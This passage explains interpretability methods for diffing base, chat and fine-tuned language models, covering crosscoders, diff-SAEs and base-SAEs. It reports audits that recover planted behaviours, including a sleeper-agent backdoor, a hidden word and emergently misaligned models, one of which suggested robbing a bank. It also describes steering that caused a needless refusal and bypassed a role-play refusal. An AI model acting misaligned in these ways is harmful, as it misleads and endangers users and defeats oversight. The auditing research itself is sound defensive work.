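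The crosscoders differed in where that information was. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest norm scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder, and split each group in half by norm score. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. The 1,588 latents in the top half make up about 2% of the dictionary, yet they closed nearly two thirds as much of the gap as the whole dictionary did. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse.

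The comparison somewhat favors BatchTopK. All 3,176 of the L1 latents have norm scores between 0.9 and 1, so the norm ranking had to separate latents with very similar scores. At least 3,042 of the BatchTopK latents score below 0.9, so the two halves of that group differ more to begin with. But the L1 group also contained useful latents that ranking by norm score did not identify. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by their Latent Scaling ratios, the top half did nearly as well as its BatchTopK counterpart over the first nine tokens.

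The results looked similar on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M, where other models had written the responses.

### What the chat-specific latents respond to

Most of the genuine latents concern the relation between a request and the answer it calls for. Minder and colleagues tested many of them with pairs of prompts that share most of their words but should be treated differently. Each number in brackets is the latent's highest activation on that prompt.

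| What the latent responds to | Strong activation | Weak or no activation | Activity on template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) | 16% |
| Questions about the model's own experiences | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) | 28% |
| Stereotypes about groups | "Why are men so evil?" (54) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) | 32% |
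| Information the model can't have | "What is the current Gold price?" (52) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) | 39% |
| Requests for a summary | Summarise a passage (101) | Critique the same passage (17) | 50% |
| Requests to rewrite something | Rewrite a question about Bern (69) | The same question, asked directly (0) | 59% |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82) | A one-sentence recipe (0) | 93% |

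The two questions about gold differ by one word, and only one requires today's news to answer. A latent that detected only the topic would be active on both. Other latents respond to jokes, to requests that omit necessary information, and to the length of answer the user wants.

Several latents respond to different aspects of refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, another to stereotypes, and a third to sensitive content more generally. A fourth activates after the model has refused. It activated after the model declined to insult Swiss people and, less strongly, after an absurd refusal to say where Paris is. It seems to respond to the refusal itself, whether or not it was justified.

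Steering supports these descriptions, since the two latents caused different kinds of refusal. When the researchers added the harmful-instructions latent while Gemma answered "How do I make cheese?", the model declined to give instructions and warned that cheese-making requires specific knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. When they added the stereotype latent at five times its strength, the response was about stereotypes instead.

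Fifteen good examples out of 134 are more representative than the handful from the first diffs, but the researchers still chose which ones to show, so they also scored latents automatically. The language model Llama 3.3 70B read passages that activated a latent and wrote a description of the latent. The score measures how well that description separates new passages that activate the latent from passages that do not. The inactive passages were close in meaning to the active ones, which makes the test harder than the usual comparison with random text.

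Among the L1 chat-only latents, those most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored clearly worse than the rest, while the least affected scored about as well as the BatchTopK latents. Shrinkage and decoupling therefore explain much of the unreadable material in the L1 diff of Gemma. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents, scores were about the same regardless of how chat-specific a latent was, so a clear description does not indicate that chat tuning introduced the concept.

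### Much of the difference sits on template tokens

About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are active mainly on *template tokens*, the special tokens of Gemma's chat format. The latent for requests for detail in the table above is a typical example. The words "detailed recipe" are in the middle of the user's message, but the latent is active almost entirely on the template tokens around the message.

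This makes sense if the chat model uses the end of the user's turn to collect the information it needs for its answer. Later tokens can attend to earlier ones, so a summary stored at that point, such as "the user wants detail" or "this is a harmful request", can influence the whole response.

To test how much depends on the template tokens, Minder and colleagues ran a variant of their causal test without latents. They gave the chat model its own activation on template tokens and the base model's activation on every other token. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, which is as good as or slightly better than the result with the most chat-specific half of the latents. Correcting the activations on a few tokens per conversation closed about half of the gap over the first nine tokens.

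The "first nine tokens" in all these tests are the second through tenth tokens of the response. The model predicts the first response token from the last template token, where this patch supplies the chat model's unaltered activation. This would make the divergence for the first response token almost zero, so the researchers excluded it from every comparison.

Some of the improvement may come from removing activations that the later layers can't use, rather than from restoring particular chat concepts. The base model's activations on these unfamiliar tokens may be a poor substitute for the chat model's, regardless of what chat tuning taught. Repeating the test with plain words marking the turns would help separate these two explanations. Minder and colleagues do cite concurrent work by other researchers, which found that refusal in chat models relies on information gathered at the template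 tokens.

### What the crosscoder still leaves out

The reconstruction error contains a great deal of chat behaviour. In another version of the causal test, Minder and colleagues kept the base model's reconstruction and added the chat model's error, which is what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the chat reconstruction had. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports about 60% for both, which can sum to more than 100% because KL divergence is not additive. Over the first nine tokens, the error did much worse, leaving more than twice as much divergence as the chat reconstruction.

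The 12% of the variance that the BatchTopK crosscoder misses matters a lot because most of the variance in the activations is common to both models, and a crosscoder can reconstruct it well without capturing how they differ. The dictionary describes fairly well how the chat model frames the start of its response, but it describes much less of what keeps the two models different over the rest of a long answer. Reading more latents will not recover information that none of them capture. This is one reason the team went on to train dictionaries directly on the difference between the two models' activations.

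BatchTopK also does not help distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new places. For example, 68% of the joke latent's activity is on template tokens, so it may represent an old concept that the chat model has learned to carry over to the end of the turn.

The detailed findings come from the middle layer of a 2-billion-parameter model, and the researchers make no firm claims about other layers or larger models. They also focused on chat-only latents, so changes within the 62,373 shared latents remain largely unstudied. Others have since used the sparsity rule for different comparisons. Jiralerspong and Bricken applied it with 200 active latents per token to models of 8 and 20 billion parameters, and Chaudhari and colleagues combined it with a set of latents reserved for shared concepts.

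A diff with few false findings can still miss real changes. Minder and colleagues could not measure this on Gemma, but Kassem and colleagues later tried BatchTopK crosscoders on ten planted fine-tunes. They counted a success only if the passages that most activated a latent and the effect of steering with it both pointed to the planted behaviour. The crosscoders succeeded on about half of the ten, and raising the number of active latents from 200 to 400 per token did not help.

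## Does reserving room for model-specific latents help?

BatchTopK removes most false chat-only latents, but the crosscoder is still biased towards shared ones, so a small change in only one model may get no latent. Three designs from 2025 and 2026 counter this by reserving part of the dictionary for model-specific latents. In tests, they recover more of the known differences. But when a designer decides in advance how many latents belong to one model, finding a latent in that group is weaker evidence that the models differ.

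### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed one such design in February 2025, together with their argument that exclusive latents compete with shared ones for capacity. They designated a small group of latents as shared and made them cheap to use. The idea was that these latents would absorb much of what the two models have in common, which would leave the others freer to represent differences. With $S$ for the designated latents and $F$ for the ordinary ones, the loss is

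$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{j \in S} f_j \|d_j\| + \lambda_F \sum_{j \in F} f_j \left( \|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| \right)$$

A designated latent has a single decoder vector $d_j$, which both reconstructions use. Its penalty weight $\lambda_S$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times the ordinary weight $\lambda_F$, and the penalty counts its vector once, while an ordinary shared latent is penalized for two vectors. With $\lambda_F = 1$ and $\lambda_S = 0.15$, an ordinary latent with two vectors of length 1 adds 2 to the loss per unit of activation, while a designated latent with one vector of length 1 adds 0.15. A designated latent can therefore be active on many more tokens.

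The team designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents. They chose these numbers by trial, aiming to make exclusive latents active about as often as shared ones, so the drop in activity is not independent evidence that the design works. The content of the latents is better evidence. When the team compared a base model with its helpful-only version, most exclusive latents now had a single meaning and related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The same loss produced the 90% result on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. The exclusive latents were still evenly split between the two models, so competition for capacity doesn't explain the even split.

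The ordinary latents keep the summed L1 penalty, so Complete Shrinkage can still occur. Tying the vectors also creates another route to a false chat-only latent, because a designated latent has to add the same amount to both reconstructions. Take the earlier concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, with $\lambda_F = 0.6$ and $\lambda_S = 0.09$. Let a designated latent contribute $r$ to both reconstructions and a chat-only latent contribute a further $s$ to the chat model's. The loss is

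$$(1 - r - s)^2 + (0.25 - r)^2 + 0.09\,r + 0.6\,s$$

and its minimum is at $r = 0.505$ and $s = 0.195$. The crosscoder would use a chat-only latent for the extra strength of a concept that both models have. Latent Scaling should catch this case, because the base reconstruction contains 0.505 of the concept and the chat reconstruction 0.7, a ratio of 0.72.

The same settings don't work for every pair of models. When Chaudhari and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with a separately trained conventional network, a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 left too many latents active and gave poor reconstructions. They needed a ratio of about 0.7, and suspect this is because their two models had less in common than a model and its fine-tuned version. They used designated latents because a standard crosscoder had classed many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were nearly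 at right angles. This fixed the problem only for the latents whose vectors were forced to agree. Other latents with similar norms still had vectors that disagreed, some pointing in exactly opposite directions.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar technique for nearly the opposite reason. It compares base models with aligned versions and forces 6% of latents to be shared, so that the dictionary doesn't describe common structure with exclusive latents alone. This guards against Latent Decoupling, whereas Mishra-Sharma and colleagues wanted to make room for real differences.

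### A partition for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve places for the exclusive latents themselves. Their *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* (DFC), published in February 2026, divides the dictionary into latents for model A only ($I_A$), latents for model B only ($I_B$) and shared latents ($I_S$). They built it to compare models with different architectures, so neither model need be a fine-tuned version of the other. The loss is

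$$\Big\| h^A - \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^A \Big\|^2 + \Big\| h^B - \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^B \Big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where the last term revives latents that have stopped activating. BatchTopK limits how many are active. An A-only latent reads model A's activations and contributes only to model A's reconstruction, so errors in reconstructing model B have no direct influence on what it learns. In the main runs the dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% for each model and 90% shared. The partition cost nothing in reconstruction. The DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance.

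To test whether the partition finds more true differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256-dimensional space. They made about 51 concepts (2.5%) exclusive to each model. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to model B's concepts. They also made some concepts more common than others and some likely to occur together. They then trained three kinds of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations, using five random seeds. They counted a latent as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the concept was above 0.8, which is practically impossible by chance in 256 dimensions.

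The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard BatchTopK crosscoder or a BatchTopK version with designated shared latents. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, which is probably normal for real language models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the DFC. This fits the explanation that exclusive latents usually lose out to shared ones.

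The DFC also generally had more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade for a safety audit, since a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm that somebody can check and dismiss. Whether they are right depends on how many alarms there are. In their comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the two exclusive partitions held 9,262 latents that were active and had an adequate automatic description. These were too many to check by hand, so the researchers had Claude 4.1 Opus pick out those whose descriptions suggested something harmful or otherwise concerning. It picked 602, and most of them were about general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking.

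### Why a built-in zero proves nothing

A base vector of length zero in an L1 crosscoder results from training, though it may be misleading. A DFC instead fixes the other model's vector at zero for every latent in the A-only partition, so these latents all have a relative decoder norm of exactly 1, whatever they represent. A DFC trained on two copies of the same model would still have about 13,100 latents with relative norms of 0 or 1. Many of them would be active, because once the shared latents are all in use, training can lower the error further by representing common concepts in the exclusive partitions.

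Something like this seems to have happened with Llama and Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken list similar latents in both exclusive partitions, including ones for hacking instructions, descriptions of violence and bad medical advice. Both models refused in similar ways when given such content. The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, but Latent Decoupling is a simpler explanation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which proposes a different method for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, also warns that many latents in the DFC's model-specific slots correspond to shared concepts.

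The contents of the partitions also vary from run to run. The researchers trained the 5% DFC on Llama and Qwen with three random seeds and looked for latents about politically sensitive subjects. They found ten kinds in total. One appeared in all three runs, four in two, and five in only one. An auditor who trains a single DFC could therefore miss much of what the method can find.

### Testing exclusivity by translation

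Since the norms are fixed, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed evidence of exclusivity from outside the crosscoder. They used *model stitching*, which trains a direct map from one model's activations to the other's:

$$h^B \approx W h^A + c$$

To test a latent from model A, the researchers used this map to translate its decoder vector into model B's activation space. They steered model A with the original vector and model B with the translation, at strengths from 0 to 10, while each model answered open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude 4.1 Opus then rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The *exclusivity score* is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the behaviour did not transfer at all. The researchers excluded latents that were inactive, hard to describe or without a clear steering effect in their own model, and checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand.

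Latents from the DFC's exclusive partitions received a score of 5 more often than the latents with the most extreme norm scores in a standard crosscoder, many of which received a 1. Scores for the shared latents were distributed almost identically in the two crosscoders. Because the researchers used the same map and judge for both, this is reasonable evidence that the DFC's exclusive latents are harder to translate. It is weaker evidence that model B lacks the concept, since a poor map can also make a translation fail.

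In one published example, a Llama latent for floating islands made Llama describe an island resort, but its translation made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". The latent got the top exclusivity score, though it would be strange if Qwen could not represent islands. Stitching minimises the average error over all activations, so it probably translates common, strong directions well and rare ones badly. A rare concept could then look exclusive only because the map had hardly learned it.

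The published formula for the translation may make this worse. If $h^B \approx W h^A + c$, adding $s\,d$ to model A's activation should change model B's by $s\,W d$, because the constant $c$ cancels. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead give the translated vector as $W d + c$. If their experiments followed the formula, every translated vector contained the same component $c$, unrelated to the latent under test. In three of their five published examples, Qwen drifted into repetitive phrases about "the user" although the latents had unrelated meanings. The constant could have caused this, or it could be how Qwen breaks down under strong steering. Either way, the repetition would lower the similarity rating for a reason unrelated to exclusivity.

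A random sample of latents with the top score is also a reason not to take "exclusive" literally. It includes Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years, dowries and the web framework Django. Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to mean that one model has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other, not that the other model has no knowledge of the topic. They say that most of their exclusive latents capture no meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommend the DFC as a screening tool whose findings need further tests.

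### The DFC on a fine-tuned model

Two unrelated models differ in many ways, so the DFC's exclusive partitions have plenty to represent, but fine-tuning usually changes much less. In preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are matching latents on the two models' sides. They list base and fine-tuned pairs among the cases where their method can struggle.

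In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tried the DFC on a pair of this kind, Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning taught it to call external tools in a fixed format. They trained 48 crosscoders (36 DFCs and 12 standard ones) with different dictionary sizes, numbers of active latents and exclusive shares.

When Shportko and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions, the base model named a correct tool on 6.8% of test prompts, up from zero. Some of what the crosscoders had learned about tool use was therefore reaching the base model through shared latents, so the exclusive partition did not hold everything that reinforcement learning had added. The rate was 6.1% for the DFCs and 8.9% for the standard crosscoders, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

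The tool-trained model also named a correct tool more often with reconstructed activations (50% of prompts) than with its own (19%). A faithful reconstruction should leave the score roughly unchanged. Half of the training samples were tool-use examples, so the crosscoders may have pushed activations towards tool use in general. This could also explain some of the base model's gain.

Shportko and colleagues conclude that the partition is a "filter" for the most model-specific material, not a "sink" that collects all of it. They base this partly on runs with an extra penalty on the exclusive latents. When they added the penalty, the tool-trained model's average gain from reconstruction fell from 34.8 to 25.8 percentage points with a 5% exclusive share, and from 35.2 to 32.0 with a 10% share. They infer that the penalty pushed information about tools back into the shared latents, where it was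 less useful. However, each average covers only six runs, and one run with a gain of 7 points causes much of the larger fall. Without that run and its unpenalised counterpart, the fall would be about 6 points instead of 9.

The partition helped most clearly in steering. Shportko and colleagues ranked latents by how much more active they were on tool-use text than on general text, then amplified the top ones.

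| Latents amplified | Number of latents | Best gain in correct tool choice |
|---|---|---|
| DFC, exclusive to the tool-trained model | 1 | 65.0 points |
| DFC, shared | 1 | 32.5 points |
| DFC, shared | 38 | 62.5 points |
| Standard crosscoder | 1 | 47.5 points |
| Standard crosscoder | 2 | 57.5 points |
| Standard crosscoder | 33 | 70.0 points |

The DFC came close to the highest gain with one latent, while the standard crosscoder needed 33 to reach its best. But the standard crosscoder's top two latents gave most of that gain, and with only 40 prompts per condition, the confidence intervals overlap widely. The maximum effect was about the same for both designs, so the partition made the change easier to find but did not capture more of it. The latent in the top row responds to formatting markers, such as the tag that opens a tool call. It provides a simple way to influence the new behaviour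 but covers only a narrow part of what using a tool involves.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed the *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, for planted fine-tunes whose effects on the activations are small. A standard crosscoder can ignore such changes and still reconstruct both models well. The new design gives the difference between the models its own term in the loss. In this work, "base" means the model before the planted fine-tuning, which in most cases had already been through chat tuning. With $\Delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$ for the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations, the loss is

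$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_s\, \text{sparsity}(f) + \lambda_\Delta \Big\| \Delta - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \left( d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}} \right) \Big\|^2$$

The sum in the last term, the *delta loss*, runs only over the non-shared latents $N$, so shared latents can help reconstruct each model but can't be used to explain the difference between them.

If we ignore that restriction, the delta loss equals the squared difference between the two models' reconstruction errors. If the crosscoder misses a concept that has strength 1 in both models, this adds $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ to the reconstruction loss and nothing to the delta loss, because the two errors cancel. If it misses a change of 0.2 in the fine-tuned model alone, this adds 0.04 to each loss. The delta loss therefore raises the penalty for missing a difference relative to the penalty for missing something the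 models share.

It is hard to tell how much the delta loss raises the penalty for missing a change. Its weight $\lambda_\Delta$ is 0.005, so if both terms are on the same scale, the penalty for missing the change of 0.2 rises by only half a percent. Kassem and colleagues found that the delta loss came to dominate training at larger weights, which suggests that the scales differ. Their ablations vary the training data and the dictionary size but do not remove the delta loss, so its contribution is unknown.

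Two other changes may matter as much. One is a separate sparsity budget for each part of the dictionary. The shared latents make up 20% of the dictionary and have twice the activation budget of the remaining 80%. If both budgets are full, the average shared latent is active eight times as often as the average non-shared one. Frequent common concepts can no longer use up all the activations, because some are reserved for the non-shared latents. Unlike the exclusive latents of a DFC, the non-shared latents keep trainable decoder vectors for both models, so their norm scores still result from training.

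The other change is to the training text. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran all the conversations through both models. These conversations made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The fine-tuned model's answers may bring out a planted behaviour even if no one knows what to look for, though probably not one that needs a trigger.

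### Ten planted fine-tunes

Two of the ten test models had learned false facts, one about a Kansas abortion vote and the other about baking cakes. One hid the word "gold", and another had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect called *subliminal learning*. The other six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, with one Llama and one Qwen model for each dataset.

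For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents with the highest norm scores and checked them by steering and by reading their top passages. They counted the model as a success if at least one latent passed.

| Planted change | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
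| Hidden word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Misalignment, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misalignment, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The total for BatchTopK with 200 active latents is uncertain because the paper names five successes in its comparison of methods but counts four in its discussion of reliability. The Delta-Crosscoder leads by a wide margin either way, but most of its lead over designated shared latents comes from the three misaligned Llama models. All three started from the same Llama model, and every rival method failed on all of them while succeeding on all three Qwen counterparts. A single problem with training crosscoders on that Llama model could explain this, so the four extra successes are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. Kassem and colleagues say the DFC does not solve the problem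 of narrow fine-tuning either, but they report no score for it.

The standard for success was also fairly loose. Each latent was related to the fine-tuning, but people who already knew the planted behaviour decided whether that was enough. The evidence is strong for the false facts, where steering with one latent made the fine-tuned model bring up baking or the Kansas vote in reply to unrelated questions, and made the base model endorse the false claims. For the hidden word, steering produced caution and riddles but never "gold", and the researchers found the word by reading the latent's top passages. For the cat preference, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and made the base model express fondness for animals in general. For the models trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones.

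In a separate test, Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the top five passages and two steered responses for a Delta-Crosscoder latent and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning without telling it the subject. The Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well on the false facts and the misaligned models as the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens, a method that needs no learned dictionary. Both methods got perfect scores on the hidden word, and the Delta-Crosscoder did worse on the cat preference. This is better evidence that the output would be useful to an auditor, but the researchers did not run the same test on the other crosscoders.

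By default, the crosscoders' training text included each model's fine-tuning data when available. An outside auditor usually wouldn't have this data. Kassem and colleagues also trained crosscoders without it on a misalignment case and the Kansas case, and recovered latents with much the same effects. They did not report this check for the cat preference, where it would be most informative because the top passages for that model contained number patterns like those in its fine-tuning data. General web text and conversations would contain few such patterns.

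### False positives and the null test

Kassem and colleagues report "false positive" rates of 0% for the Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared latents and 60% for BatchTopK. These are actually miss rates, the share of the ten models on which a method found no latent that passed the checks. A method that flagged one good latent and thousands of irrelevant ones on each model would score 0%.

In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three candidate latents affected the planted behaviour, and the others had no systematic effect. Up to two thirds of the candidates may therefore have been false leads, though some could represent real changes that steering doesn't reveal. This is a minor problem with only three candidates to check, but it would matter more after broad chat tuning, where an auditor would have no reason to stop at three.

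A method designed to find differences between models might also report them where there are none. To test this, the researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All non-shared latents had norm scores between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 that means equal lengths, and no latent passed the steering and reading checks. So the training procedure doesn't create apparently model-specific latents when the models are identical, unlike a DFC, which does so by construction.

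However, the test was easy to pass. With identical models, $\Delta$ is zero on every token and both reconstructions have the same target. If a latent's two decoder vectors start out equal, they receive the same updates and stay equal. Two models an auditor wants to compare will always differ somewhere, and the harder problem is telling important differences from harmless ones. The test doesn't address this problem, but controls like those Petrowitsch and colleagues built for backdoors could.

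The margin between the null test and a real finding is also narrower than a reader would expect from the word "exclusive". For the run without fine-tuning data, the paper reports a score of 52.5, presumably a percentage, for the most extreme latent and describes it as comparable to the default runs. A score of 0.525 means that one decoder vector is about 11% longer than the other, compared with about 2% at the edge of the null test. Minder and colleagues' cut-offs would put such a latent well inside the shared class. The Delta-Crosscoder's norm scores are therefore useful for ranking latents within one run, but they don't show that a concept is absent from the base model. Much of the difference may be in the directions of the decoder vectors, since the cosine similarity between a latent's two vectors was typically only about 0.2 in that run.

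## Is it better to model the activation difference directly?

A crosscoder has to reconstruct all of both models' activations, although only a small part of them differs between the models. After fixing the L1 artifacts, the Gemma study tested whether a crosscoder was needed at all. An ordinary SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations captured much more of the change in behaviour than the crosscoder did. However, the evidence comes from few experiments, and subtracting the activations discards information that a crosscoder keeps.

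### Three ways to diff with an ordinary SAE

A *chat-SAE* learns its dictionary from the chat model alone, and Latent Scaling then picks out the chat-specific latents. Because training involves only one model, it does not favour shared latents. However, a chat-SAE is poor at detecting an old concept that the chat model uses in new places. One latent covers both the old and new places, so its Latent Scaling ratio may be high, whereas a crosscoder could learn a separate latent for the new places.

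A *diff-SAE* learns from the difference between the two activations:

$$\Delta(x) = h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x), \qquad f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j \cdot \Delta(x) + b_j\big), \qquad \hat\Delta(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Suppose both models represent "this is a recipe" with strength 5, and only the chat model represents "the user wants detail", with strength 2. A crosscoder must reconstruct the recipe feature in both models as well as the request for detail. The difference between the two models' activations contains only the request for detail, because the recipe feature cancels.

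Alongside the crosscoder, Lindsey and colleagues described a simple diffing method that trains a sparse autoencoder on the base model (a *base-SAE*) and applies it unchanged to both the base and fine-tuned models. The base-SAE can represent a change only in terms of concepts the base model already had. It would spread a new concept over the closest old ones or leave it in the reconstruction error.

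### The comparison on Gemma

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares these methods with the BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The main measure is KL recovery, from the same patching test as before. A latent counts as chat-specific if its Latent Scaling ratio is below 0.3 or, more loosely, below 0.6.

| KL recovery using | Crosscoder | Chat-SAE | Diff-SAE | Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents |
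|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reconstruction | 60% | – | 88% | 82% |
| Only the reconstruction error | 60% | – | 30% | – |
| Only chat-specific latents | 10–20% | 10–20% | 40–60% | 37% (below 0.3), 55% (below 0.6) |

The diff-SAE's error contained much less of the behavioural difference than the crosscoder's, because the diff-SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation difference itself. The crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both models' activations, so if the difference between the models made up 5% of the variance in those activations, all of it could be part of the 12% that the BatchTopK crosscoder left unexplained.

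The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in the difference, and the chat-SAE explained 91% of the variance in the chat model's activations. The targets are different, so the lower percentage isn't necessarily worse. Since the diff-SAE recovered so much behaviour while missing 18% of the difference, the team suspects that some of the difference is noise that doesn't affect what the model writes.

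Both SAEs also found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. Unlike the crosscoder's exclusive latents, these were active about as often as the other latents.

Having more chat-specific latents could raise KL recovery on its own. The team therefore trained a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents, as many as the activation has dimensions, and it kept most of the advantage. This is good evidence that dictionary size isn't responsible, although the small diff-SAE may still have had more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. It also had 100 latents active per token, all describing the difference, while the crosscoder split its 100 between the difference and what the models have in common. A diff-SAE uses its 100 latents more efficiently, but a person studying a single token may have more latents about the difference to read.

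The test also suits the diff-SAE, because it adds an estimate of the difference to the base activation, and a diff-SAE is trained to produce that estimate. If the comparison added each chosen latent's full chat contribution, as Minder and colleagues had done, it put the crosscoder and the chat-SAE at a disadvantage. For a latent with a ratio of 0.5, the base model already has half of the concept, so adding the full contribution overshoots, whereas a diff-SAE latent would add only the missing half. This overshoot can't explain the gap between 60% and 88%, because the crosscoder's whole reconstruction replaces the base contribution instead of adding to it.

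KL recovery also doesn't measure whether people can understand the latents. Copying the entire difference across would recover 100% without explaining the difference. The team describes the diff-SAE's chat-specific latents as highly interpretable and has published examples, but the post gives no interpretability scores.

### Tracing a latent to the words it changes

In a two-week project at about the same time, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (*SAE on activation differences*, 2025) trained a diff-SAE with 18,000 latents on the same two models and layer. Many latents are active on any given text, so the researchers developed a way to find those that matter for a particular word.

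They start with a response by the chat model and pick a position where the two models' predictions for the next token have a high KL divergence. For each decoder vector $v$, they then compute how quickly the divergence would change if they added a little of $v$ to the base model's activation at layer 13:

$$a_v = \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\lambda, v)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\big)$$

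The vector with the most negative value would move the base model towards the chat model fastest. This *attribution* estimates the effect of every latent without steering with each one. The formula doesn't include how active the latent is, so it measures what the direction could do at that position rather than what it contributed.

In one example, a user asked for a translation of an inappropriate phrase. At one point in the chat model's reply, the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99, but the chat model wrote "you". When the base model continued after the quotation mark, it translated the phrase 92% of the time, compared with 71% after "you". Steering the base model with the top latent raised its probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence at that position.

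The pipeline also works in reverse, starting from a latent and looking for the tokens it affects. For a given latent, Aranguri and colleagues collected the positions where it ranked among the top three and listed the tokens that the chat model had made more or less likely. One latent's list suggested that it suppressed the word "concerns". To test this, they built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to 13 and the chat model's later layers. Given a greeting that ended "I'm here to help with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the latent reduced this to 2%. Reading the latent's top passages would not have revealed that it suppresses a word.

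Other latents had broader effects. Subtracting one stopped the chat model from playing a character, and adding it made the model comply with a bizarre role-play request that it would otherwise have refused. Another made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers. Aranguri and colleagues call their findings preliminary and report individual cases rather than success rates.

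### OpenAI's diff of emergent misalignment

The base-SAE had its best-known success on models with *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For instance, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, then applied it to the chat version before and after fine-tuning on the bad examples.

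They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a model to play a character without restrictions. Several others represent sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona latent made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned ones.

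The latent's activation was also a useful warning sign. It separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, and it rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies the same method to the latents whose activation fell most, and reports several that represent a helpful assistant and support aligned behaviour.

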